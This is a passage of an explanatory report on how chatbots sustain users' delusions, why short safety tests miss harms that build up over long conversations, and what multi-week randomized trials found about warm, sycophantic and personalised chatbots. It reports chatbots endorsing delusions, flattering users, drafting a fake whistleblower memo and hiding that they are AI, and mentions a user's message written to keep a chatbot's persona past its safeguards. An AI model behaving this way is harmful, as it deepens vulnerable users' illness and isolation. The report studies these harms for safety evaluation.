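In the model, the chatbot does much more to sustain a delusion than to start one. With the average estimates, a user whose recent messages have all been delusional has a 51% chance of writing another delusional message if the chatbot has stayed sensible throughout, and a 72% chance if it has endorsed a delusion in every reply. For a user who has written nothing delusional so far, the same difference in replies raises the chance only from 5% to 11%.

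Users' messages and the chatbot's replies thus form a feedback loop, in which each side's output raises the chance of more from the other. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, argue that this loop distinguishes chatbots from social media feeds, where influence runs largely one way. A feed can show a user many videos about a conspiracy, but it does not develop the user's own half-formed theory and return it to them.

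### From one conversation to the next

The model can describe a thread that runs for days, but it can't show how a delusion carries over from one thread to another, which is a major gap for studying longitudinal harm. It resets every score to zero when a new conversation begins, and it keeps each user's baseline fixed over time.

The most obvious way harm builds up across conversations is through the user, who remembers what was said yesterday and comes back still believing it. Some users in the logs also took steps to carry the delusion into new conversations. One asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into one conversation after another, revising it along the way. Others invented rituals or coded messages to check that they were still talking to "their" chatbot.

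Memory can do the same thing automatically. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, point out that ChatGPT gained memory across chats in April 2025, the month of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. They analysed 185 accounts of harm that the Human Line Project had collected through an online form, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Of the 86 accounts that gave a date for the onset of harm, most gave one between April and September 2025. As with the Vanderbilt cases, this may only reflect growing use. The dates also can't separate the effect of memory from that of the update, because both came in the same month.

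The same accounts suggest that harm builds up slowly. The median length of chatbot use was 12 months, while symptoms had lasted a median of 4 months, so people had apparently often used a chatbot for some time before symptoms began. However, only 64 accounts included the length of use and only 84 included the duration of symptoms, and these were not necessarily the same accounts.

Part of the loop happens outside the chat. When Ruth cancels dinner with her friends, she has a free evening for the chatbot and fewer people to question her business plan. Companionship was the most common reason for use in the 185 accounts (20.0%), and social isolation was a common outcome (56.8%). Loneliness could have led people to the chatbot, the chatbot could have drawn them away from others, or each could have reinforced the other. Analyzing messages alone can't settle which happened, because events like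 cancelled dinners mostly don't appear in the chat log.

### Was the illness already under way?

Everything in the logs also fits a less alarming explanation, in which the user was already becoming ill and the chatbot only supplied material for the delusion. For decades, psychiatrists have seen radio and television shape the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. On this view, a man in the early stages of mania would have come to believe he had made a great discovery anyway, and would have got worse about as quickly if he had spent those weeks writing in a notebook instead.

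The two-way model seems to count against this, because the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's next message even after the model accounts for the user's own earlier messages. Statisticians call this Granger causality. It means that one thing comes before another and helps to predict it. A cause must do this, but something that is not a cause can do it too. Suppose a user hints that the numbers on passing cars mean something, but so vaguely that the labelling model marks the message "not delusional". The chatbot then writes that the numbers may be a message, and the user agrees. In the data, the chatbot's message is the first one labelled delusional, although the user has believed this since morning. Such cases may not be rare, since the labelling model missed about a fifth of the user messages that human raters considered delusional. A worsening illness that neither side mentions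 would have a similar effect, as would a run of sleepless nights.

The sample is also biased, because all 19 users had a severe episode and then gave their logs to researchers studying chatbot harm. As in other case collections, people who received similar replies but did not become delusional are missing, so even a perfect model of the 19 could show only how delusional conversations unfold among people who became delusional. An experiment could settle the matter, but it would require assigning some vulnerable people to a chatbot that endorses delusions, which would be unethical. The logs are still useful as test material, and *DelusionEval* (2026) uses them to measure how newer chatbots behave.

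A clean medical history doesn't rule out the rival explanation, because a first episode may have been developing before the first message. Of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied, 32.4% mentioned an earlier mental illness and 5.9% an earlier psychotic disorder. The first figure is almost certainly too low, because the form for relatives had no question about past diagnoses. Among people who reported on themselves, it was 54.7%. The raters suspected a first episode of mental illness in 44.9% of the accounts and a worsening of an existing one in 11.4%, though they often disagreed about which accounts described a first episode. The accounts also aren't fully independent of the 19 logs, since many of those logs come from the same support group.

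The two accounts can both be true. Psychiatrists distinguish what triggers an illness from what keeps it going, and Au Yeung and colleagues note that existing diagnoses may already have room for chatbot use in either role. Moore similarly says in Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) that constant enthusiasm from a chatbot can destabilise a user "who is primed for delusion". Clinical delusions differ from the odd beliefs that many healthy people hold in how firmly people hold them, how much of their thinking they take up and how much distress they cause. Mehta and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could make a user hold a belief more firmly and think about it more, even if the belief was the user's own. A developer who accepted this would have reason to expect harm among users who were already unwell, regardless of how the chatbot affects other users.

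Simulated users let researchers approximate experiments that would be unethical to run on real people. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) built one group of simulated users from the posts of Reddit users who often wrote about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations, and another from the posts of people who had never joined such discussions. Each simulated user talked to a chatbot for 34 turns. Delusion-related language increased in the first group and stayed level or declined in the second, which fits the idea that some users are primed for delusion. When the researchers told the chatbot at each turn how delusional the user's latest message sounded, the chatbot became more cautious, and delusion-related language in the first group fell instead of rising.

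The chatbot's behaviour therefore caused the difference, at least for these simulated users. But each user was a language model imitating five old posts, with no illness that could change independently of the conversation. It may also have been as prone as the chatbot to keep going in the direction the conversation had already taken.

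## Why do single-turn and short tests miss these harms?

Wang, Ho and Koyejo point out in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (2025) that researchers nearly always test a model by asking it one question at a time, with no memory of earlier ones. Ruth had about a thousand turns with her chatbot in six weeks. That difference in number alone would hide some failures from the tests, even if her last turn were as safe as her first.

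### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose each turn fails with probability *p*, regardless of what came before. The chance that *n* turns all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a chatbot fails on one turn in 10,000 (*p* = 0.0001), a test of 1,000 prompts will find no failures about 90% of the time. But someone who averages 25 turns a day has about 9,000 turns in a year, and a 59% chance of at least one failure.

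| Failure rate per turn | Chance that 1,000 test prompts all pass | Chance that a user meets a failure in 9,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 59% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 0.9% |

Rates like these are realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a check in which the company had the new model rewrite the last reply in a sample of real conversations, then estimated how often the results would break its rules. OpenAI expected 99.9534% of outputs to comply with its harassment policy and about one in 2,100 to violate it, before any other safeguards were applied.

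A developer doesn't know *p* and has to estimate it from the test results. If a test of *n* prompts finds no failures, the highest *p* that would still give a 5% chance of that result is the solution to (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials in which no patient had a particular side effect.

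After 1,000 test prompts without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, 95% of people who used the chatbot as much as Ruth would encounter a failure. To be confident that a user with 9,000 turns had less than a 1% chance of encountering one, a developer would need to test about 2.7 million prompts without a failure.

The number of tests needed also depends on how bad a mistake would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a hypothetical regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a release unnecessarily, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. On the paper's assumptions, this regulator needs 915 trials without a failure if an unsafe model would fail once in 100 trials, and about 92,000 if it would fail once in 10,000. According to the paper, current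 practice can easily supply 915 trials but not 92,000.

All of this assumes that graders can recognise a failure. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI, they agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time, so a result of zero failures partly depends on who did the grading.

### When turns depend on one another

The formula assumes that turns are independent and all have the same *p*. If a developer measures *p* on prompts with no history, the formula will probably underestimate the risk in long conversations, because earlier turns can make a failure more likely.

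OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The company said it was strengthening safeguards in long conversations and researching how to keep them working across conversations. By October, it estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures.

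Even a gradual increase in *p* can greatly raise the risk of failure in a long conversation. Suppose *p* is one in 10,000 for the first 50 turns and doubles after every further 50. A 300-turn conversation then has a 27% chance of at least one failure, compared with 3% if *p* had stayed constant. Single-prompt tests would accurately estimate the starting rate, but the risk for the whole conversation would be nine times what that rate implies.

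Dependence between turns can also make the formula overestimate a user's chance of seeing a failure. If failures cluster, as delusional replies did in the logs of the 19 users, fewer people will see one than the average rate implies, but those who do may see dozens. OpenAI's harassment estimate is an average over all traffic, so most users may never see harassing output while a few who ask for it see it several times.

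The user changes too. Encouraging Ruth to start a business is riskier in her fifth week than in her first, because by then she is short of sleep and has stopped asking anyone else. In August 2025, OpenAI gave a more extreme example of someone who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. The company wrote that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity.

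Some harms occur without any single turn failing. Each of the forty sympathetic replies about Ruth's sister would pass a single-turn test. The measured *p* is then zero, so the predicted chance of failure over any number of turns is also zero. Running more prompts would only make the developer more confident in this wrong prediction.

One way around this is to count people instead of turns. Drug researchers do the same when they apply the rule of three to patients rather than pills. One user's experience is roughly independent of another's, and a person's state after three months reflects all the replies together. But this takes far more time and many more people. If 1,000 people used a chatbot for three months and none became delusional, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, researchers would have to follow about 300,000 people and find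 no cases. Some researchers try to avoid that wait by simulating a month's use.

Better statistics can't remove the difficulty. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a rule in which the developer updates an upper limit on the chance of a failure not seen before as results come in, and stops testing once that limit is low enough. The simplest version requires inputs to be drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Turns in a conversation don't meet that condition, and while whole histories of use might, each would take weeks or months to collect.

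### Testing the model and testing the product

Researchers usually reach a model through its API (application programming interface), which lets software exchange messages with it directly. Most people use a website or app instead, where the company may add its own instructions, filters and memory. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested whether results differ between the API and the ChatGPT website. They used each of 14 opening messages, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and homemade physics, to start a 20-turn conversation with GPT-4o and with GPT-5 through both channels. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user in all 56 conversations, and research assistants copied its messages into the website by hand. Two research assistants graded each reply for four undesirable behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and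 four desirable ones, such as referring the user to outside help.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much undesirable behaviour through the API as on the website. It also referred users to help 40 times as often on the website. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the website version behaved worse. Researchers therefore can't estimate how the product behaves by adjusting API results by a fixed amount.

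Test length also mattered. On the website, the two models referred users to help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so most around turn 4 and less often after that, while GPT-5 made few referrals at first and more as the conversation went on. A five-turn test would have made GPT-4o look better on this measure, although a referral is probably more useful once the user's delusions have grown. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o eventually offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials, and then a fake internal response denying everything.

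Kirgis and colleagues also found that results can go out of date within weeks. In August 2025, tests with an existing benchmark had found about ten times as much undesirable as desirable behaviour in GPT-5 through the API. When they ran the same 14 opening messages through the same API model in early October, desirable behaviour was more common by a similar factor. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) records an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, which may explain the change. The API model had kept the same name, so an outside tester could easily have missed the change.

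The study is small, and the two graders' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41, although the main results held with either grader's scores. The researchers ran the website conversations in temporary chats so that earlier conversations couldn't influence later ones. This made the comparison cleaner but left out memory, which they suspect helps reinforce delusions.

Wang and colleagues included people's own histories by asking 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts. They compared the replies with those from repeated API calls to the same models. When the prompt asked for five company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API replies but only 35% of the replies in users' accounts. On one medical question with four possible answers, the API never produced some of the answers that users received.

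The study measured how varied the answers were, not harm, and it can't separate the effect of a user's history from other differences between an account and the API. Still, it exposes a problem that the rule of three can't fix, which is that a thousand API calls sample only the replies that a user with no history would get. If a bad reply appears only when the context includes a lost job and a month of late-night conversations, those calls will never produce it.

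Wang and colleagues also tried to imitate personal histories by adding other people's past conversations to the API prompts. On 23% of 514 exam questions, GPT-4o mini then gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten ordinary runs. Invented user profiles made recommendations more varied than in real accounts. More variety isn't necessarily more realistic, so Wang and colleagues want companies to share anonymised or synthetic profiles that resemble real users' profiles.

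### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o without testing it for sycophancy, and the updated model proved sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI later concluded that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. Memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it increased sycophancy generally.

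OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, as did its A/B test, a small trial comparing users' reactions to the old and new versions. Some expert testers sensed a problem when they tried the model by hand, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company was researching emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of release testing. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and released the update.

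The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people then used ChatGPT each week.

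Because this fault did not take months to appear, a short test that gave the model bad ideas and counted how often it praised them might well have caught it. The A/B test involved real users, but it measured whether they liked the replies, and people often like being agreed with. Neither kind of test would have shown how the update would affect someone who used it for six months.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results were good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and release some updates to volunteers first. In training, it planned to rely more on long-term user satisfaction. That should help with replies that people enjoy at first and later regret, but satisfaction is not the same as wellbeing, and Ruth might have said in week five that she was very satisfied.

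Even after these changes, OpenAI still had no standard release test for emotional reliance, or for replies to users who showed signs of delusion or mania, when it released the 15 August version of GPT-5. It later created both tests and ran them on the August model and the October update. The table shows the results alongside those for an existing test on self-harm. A perfect score is 1.

| Test | August version | October version |
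|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Delusion, psychosis and mania | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Self-harm intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |

The low August scores show that a test of individual replies could have revealed serious faults before release if OpenAI had written it in time. They don't mean that half or more of ordinary replies were unsafe, because OpenAI built these tests from cases that its existing models handled badly. By March 2026, OpenAI had added tests in which a simulated user responds to the model over a long conversation. Because some problems may emerge only over a long exchange, these tests judge every reply, whereas its standard tests had judged only the final one.

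### The case for short tests

Developers can cheaply repeat short tests on every new model. These tests can also find many failures faster than long tests would, such as a chatbot claiming to be human in its first reply.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran a short test of this kind on 26 models. The researchers collected 969 opening messages, taken or rewritten from real ChatGPT conversations, and checked the replies for behaviour such as flattery, made-up personal experiences and offering the chatbot as a substitute for other people. Because the process is automated, they could add four new models in September 2026 and compare them with older ones on the same questions. The lowest violation rate had fallen from 27.2% of checks, for a model released in April, to 13.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 had a slightly lower overall violation rate than its predecessor, but when users treated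 it as a real person, its rate of failing to disclose that it was an AI was 16.3 percentage points higher.

To test whether such results hold later in a conversation, Huang and colleagues used 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply was clean but a later one was not. They gave each new model the real conversation up to a certain point and scored its next reply. Fifteen models took both this test and the one on opening messages, and their rankings on the two had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) found almost the same correlation between its single-turn and multi-turn scores. A developer choosing between two models can therefore learn a good deal from a short test.

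Anyone who tested only opening messages would still badly misjudge some models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th in the longer conversations, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech far more often there. In the Chinese study, DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

A model can rank well and still be unsafe. Grok-4.7 came first in both tests by Huang and colleagues, yet it broke at least one rule on 32% of opening messages and in 39% of longer conversations. The second figure is higher partly because each conversation gave the model several chances to fail. The researchers also left out rules about long-term use, such as supporting users who want to limit their time with the chatbot, because a single reply can't show whether a product follows them. No conversation went beyond five turns, so the results can't show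 whether the ranking would be the same at turn 500 or in week six.

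## What have trials with real users over several weeks found?

Since 2025, researchers have run several trials that randomly assigned people to different chatbots, or to none, and followed them for between five days and four weeks. That is longer than a five-turn test can cover, but still short of six weeks. The trials found small average changes in how attached people became to a chatbot and how they felt about other people. They found little sign that one kind of chatbot was worse than another for mental health.

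### What random assignment can isolate

When people choose which chatbot to use and for how long, heavy users also differ from light users in other ways. They may already be lonelier or sleep worse. Random assignment addresses this problem because chance decides who gets which chatbot. If the groups are large enough, they start out similar, so researchers can attribute later differences between them to the assignment.

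A trial measures the effect of whatever differs between its groups. If half the participants get a warm chatbot and half get a cold one, the trial can measure the effect of warmth but can't show whether either chatbot is better than no chatbot. A change that appears in every group is also hard to interpret. If everyone feels closer to their chatbot by day five, the conversations may be the reason, but so may answering the same questionnaire five times.

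Many of these trials report differences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve and two groups differ by 0.2, a random member of the higher group will outscore a random member of the lower one 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

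### Heavy use and worse outcomes

The best-known trial, by MIT and OpenAI, gave 981 people access to ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. In an early version of the results, voice chatbots appeared to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, though less so among heavy users. In the latest version, from October 2025, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes.

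People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. This finding attracted a lot of press coverage, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so the trial can't show that heavier use caused the worse outcomes. Loneliness may lead people to talk to a chatbot for longer, or something else may cause both. OpenAI described such links as "not causal".

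The researchers adjusted for how lonely each participant was at the start, which removes some of the confounding but can't account for events during the trial. For example, a participant who lost her job in the second week would probably have used the chatbot more and seen less of her friends, and her starting loneliness score could not have accounted for either change. The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is therefore compatible with the chatbot doing harm, having no effect, or helping lonely people a little. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to assign some people to long daily use and others to short use.

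The trial also included very little use that most people would call heavy. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and even the most active person averaged less than 28 minutes. According to his family's complaint, Adam Raine averaged 3.7 hours a day by March 2025, about 40 times the trial's average.

### Warmth as a dose

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot itself much more precisely. They studied what happens when a model behaves as if it were seeking a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings and experiences, or showing a personal interest in the user. They changed the model's internal calculations with a steering vector instead of telling it in words to be warmer.

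A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through many layers of calculation. The researchers trained a vector *v*, another list of numbers, on thousands of pairs of replies in which one sought a relationship and the other avoided it. At one middle layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, they then replaced the activations *h* with

*h* + *λv*

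The multiplier *λ* sets how relationship-seeking the model is. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it is strongly relationship-seeking, and at −1 it is cold and formal. In a calibration study with 297 people, participants perceived the model as steadily more relationship-seeking as *λ* rose, and its replies stayed coherent. Steering was harder for users to undo than a written instruction. When the model received a simulated request to change its manner halfway through a test, the steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models with written instructions moved by about four points.

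In the main trial, 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race, signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment determined which of five doses they got (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), whether they discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. About nine in ten completed the month.

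People rated the model on scales from 0 to 100. Averaged over the month, they found the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones and 5.4 points more likeable, but no more helpful. Ratings did not simply rise with the dose. The researchers fitted a curve of the form

score = *a* + *b*₁*λ* + *b*₂*λ*² + *b*₃*λ*³

and found that *b*₁ was positive while *b*₂ and *b*₃ were negative. For small positive doses the first term matters most and the score rises, but near *λ* = 1 the other two pull it back down. Engagement, attachment and the wish for AI companionship in future all peaked at about +0.5. The trial tested no doses between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, so the exact peak is uncertain, but very strong warmth clearly put people off.

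Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale. The typical 2025 model behaved like a steered model with a *λ* of about 0.28, and newer models tended to be warmer. A company that kept adjusting such a model towards what users enjoy would therefore also move it towards the *λ* at which people became most attached.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the urge to have it again). The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes she no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this difference by measuring both at least weekly.

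People liked the warm models slightly less with each session and the cold ones gradually more. In the first session, they found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. A trial that measured only first reactions would have made warmth look almost three times as appealing as it was a month later. OpenAI's small trial of the GPT-4o update in April 2025 had this weakness. Even so, a longer trial would not have reversed the result, because people still preferred the warm models after four weeks.

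To measure wanting, the researchers mainly asked people each Friday how much they agreed that they were sad the week's conversations were over. Reported sadness was 6 points higher with the warm models, and it rose over the month in every group. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good and the question meant something different. The ending can't fully explain the results, because everyone faced it and sadness still rose faster with the warm models. The estimates imply that the gap between warm and cold models widened by nearly three points over the month. Over the same period, people in all groups came to feel less understood by the chatbot, and the decline was faster with the warm models.

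At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down. Participants could leave at once or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% stayed. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one session with the chatbot, the odds of saying goodbye were half as high, which implies a rate of about 28%. Politeness may explain many of the goodbyes in both groups. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups, so the difference is only suggestive.

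Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. For 23% of them, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. There was one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 people who had personal conversations with a warm model instead of policy conversations with a cold one.

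A small fall in liking and a small rise in sadness were enough for a user to be counted, so these figures don't mean that one user in 23 became addicted. They also add little new evidence. Since wanting was rising for most people and liking for warm models was falling on average, more people in the warm groups were bound to fit the pattern.

After a month, the warm and cold models had indistinguishable effects on mental health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires into two scores, one for emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) and one for social health (loneliness and contact with others). The difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). Both intervals rule out even a small average effect by the usual standard. People felt slightly better right after talking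 to a warm model, but this benefit shrank over the month.

The topic of conversation had a small effect. People assigned to talk about their own problems ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They also relied on the chatbot more, and this gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Compared with the one-session group, people who discussed policy had better emotional health, and those who discussed their problems had about the same. If that comparison is fair, discussing policy daily improved emotional health, while discussing personal problems neither improved nor harmed it.

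### Relationships with other people

Warmer chatbots also tend to agree with users more. When Kirk and colleagues ran a standard sycophancy test over a slightly wider range of warmth settings than they used in the trial, the model's score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. Their trial therefore can't separate the effect of a friendly manner from the effect of being told you are right.

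Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, changed only how GPT-4o responded to people's views and kept the instructions on tone the same. One version affirmed the user's views, a neutral one presented several perspectives, and a third challenged the user. The researchers passed each of the neutral version's replies through the model again to remove leftover praise. They assigned 1,364 American adults to one of these chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns each over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

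At the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (an average of 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.20), though they spent just as much time with other people. Their inclination to ask the chatbot for personal advice had also come closer to their inclination to ask friends and family.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the sycophantic chatbot raised the standard by which people judged everyone else. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points, and a statistical analysis linked this narrower gap to about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. The researchers controlled which chatbot people used but not how understood they felt, so the 41% estimate depends on assumptions that can't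 be tested with the trial's data. They also tested another possible explanation, that people came away blaming the friend or partner they had complained about. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not increase blame.

The difference in satisfaction is a fifth of a point, and the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory outcome, not a main one. They found no effect on how understood people felt by others or how open they were to being wrong, which were two of the main outcomes. The published comparison is with the neutral chatbot, so we can't tell from it whether sycophancy lowered satisfaction or neutral advice raised it. The group without a chatbot could have helped answer this, but it completed surveys only at the beginning and end.

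Ruth's case looks like a stronger version of this effect, except that she stopped seeing her friends, while the people in the trial saw theirs as often as before but enjoyed it slightly less. The three-week trial was too short to show whether this dissatisfaction would lead to withdrawal after a few more months or fade as the novelty wore off.

In an earlier trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships.

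That result is only weakly reassuring because the trial was small. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would have only about a 27% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found. Adjusting for people's starting scores would improve that chance, but the trial could still easily have missed a real effect of that size.

Guingrich and Graziano did find that Replika users who had a stronger desire for company at the start tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and that those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships. But they measured only the size of these effects, not whether they were good or bad. On their seven-point scale from harmful to helpful, 1 and 7 both counted as three points from neutral.

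In the trial by MIT and OpenAI, people who saw the chatbot as a potential friend were also more likely to have bad outcomes. Neither trial assigned people to see a chatbot as a friend, so this may be because lonely people are more likely both to see it as one and to fare badly. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm models moved people 14 points towards "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, one of the largest effects in that trial. A developer can therefore expect a warmer model to seem more like a friend, but the evidence that seeing it as one harms other relationships is still only correlational.

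### Repetition and memory

Memory is one of the features people most often suspect of deepening attachment. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested it by having people talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had no personal information, another received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire. The analysis covers the 992 people who finished all five sessions and passed at least one attention check.

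People felt closer to the chatbot with each session (*d* = 0.19 per session), found it more competent and useful, and became more willing to act on its advice. Personalisation made no significant difference to how close they felt at the start or how quickly that closeness grew. People also revealed more about themselves each day. Disclosures rose slightly faster in the memory group, although people in that group did not report being more open.

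After the first session, people with either kind of personalised chatbot were less willing to follow its advice than people with the ordinary one (*d* = −0.35 and −0.41). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may be put off by a chatbot that seems to know them before they have got to know it. But the memory version had no personal details to use on the first day, so its instructions on how to personalise replies may have been enough to put people off.

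The trial by Kirk and colleagues also found few effects of memory over four weeks, although people clearly noticed it. Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend but made no difference to how much people liked it or to their mental health. Both trials count against the idea that memory alone makes the average user much more attached. They are weaker evidence about delusions, because memory in these trials held at most a month of short conversations on assigned topics, which is much less material than a user produces by spending weeks developing a theory of the universe.

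Repetition seems to matter more, but its effect is difficult to isolate. Akbulut and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so closeness could have grown because people were getting used to the study or because later topics were more personal. Kirk and colleagues could compare daily conversations with a single session, and they randomly assigned the chatbot's level of warmth in the one-session group too. A month after the single session, warmth had no detectable effect on people's wish for AI companionship or their belief that AI systems are conscious. After a month of daily conversations, it had increased the wish for companionship by about 6 points and the belief in AI consciousness by about 5.

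This looks like an effect that builds up with use, but timing could also explain it. The daily users answered these questions right after their final conversation, while the others had not spoken to the chatbot for a month. A single conversation might have had a similar effect that wore off. The goodbye task avoids this problem because both groups did it right after talking to the chatbot. In that task too, the chatbot's level of warmth made a difference only among the daily users.

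### Why the results differ

| Trial | People | Length | Amount of use | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT and OpenAI | 981 | 4 weeks | about 5 minutes a day on average | text or voice, and type of conversation |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | 5–10 minutes each weekday | warm or cold chatbot |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | 12 conversations of 7–20 turns | sycophantic or neutral chatbot |
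| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | 5 days | 15–20 minutes a day | personalised or ordinary chatbot |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | at least 10 minutes a day | Replika or word games |

Some of the results seem to conflict. In an American trial, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot made social life less satisfying, while in a larger British trial, Kirk and colleagues found that warmth had no effect on social health. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the British trial was easily big enough to detect a difference of 0.2. But the two trials measured different things. A person can have as many friends as before, feel no lonelier and still find time with them a bit less rewarding. The American trial also used topics on which agreement was most likely to do damage, while half of the British participants discussed policy.

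The trials also had conflicting results on whether people feel more understood over time. This feeling fell over four weeks in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but rose over three weeks in the one by Ibrahim and colleagues, even though that chatbot had no memory. Closeness rose over five days in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues. An early rise followed by a slow decline would explain part of this, since Kirk and colleagues first asked the question at the end of week one and could have missed the rise. It doesn't explain the three-week rise that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Their trial used a different model from the one Kirk and colleagues used and had people discuss a personal dilemma every time, and nobody has compared the two designs directly to see which difference matters.

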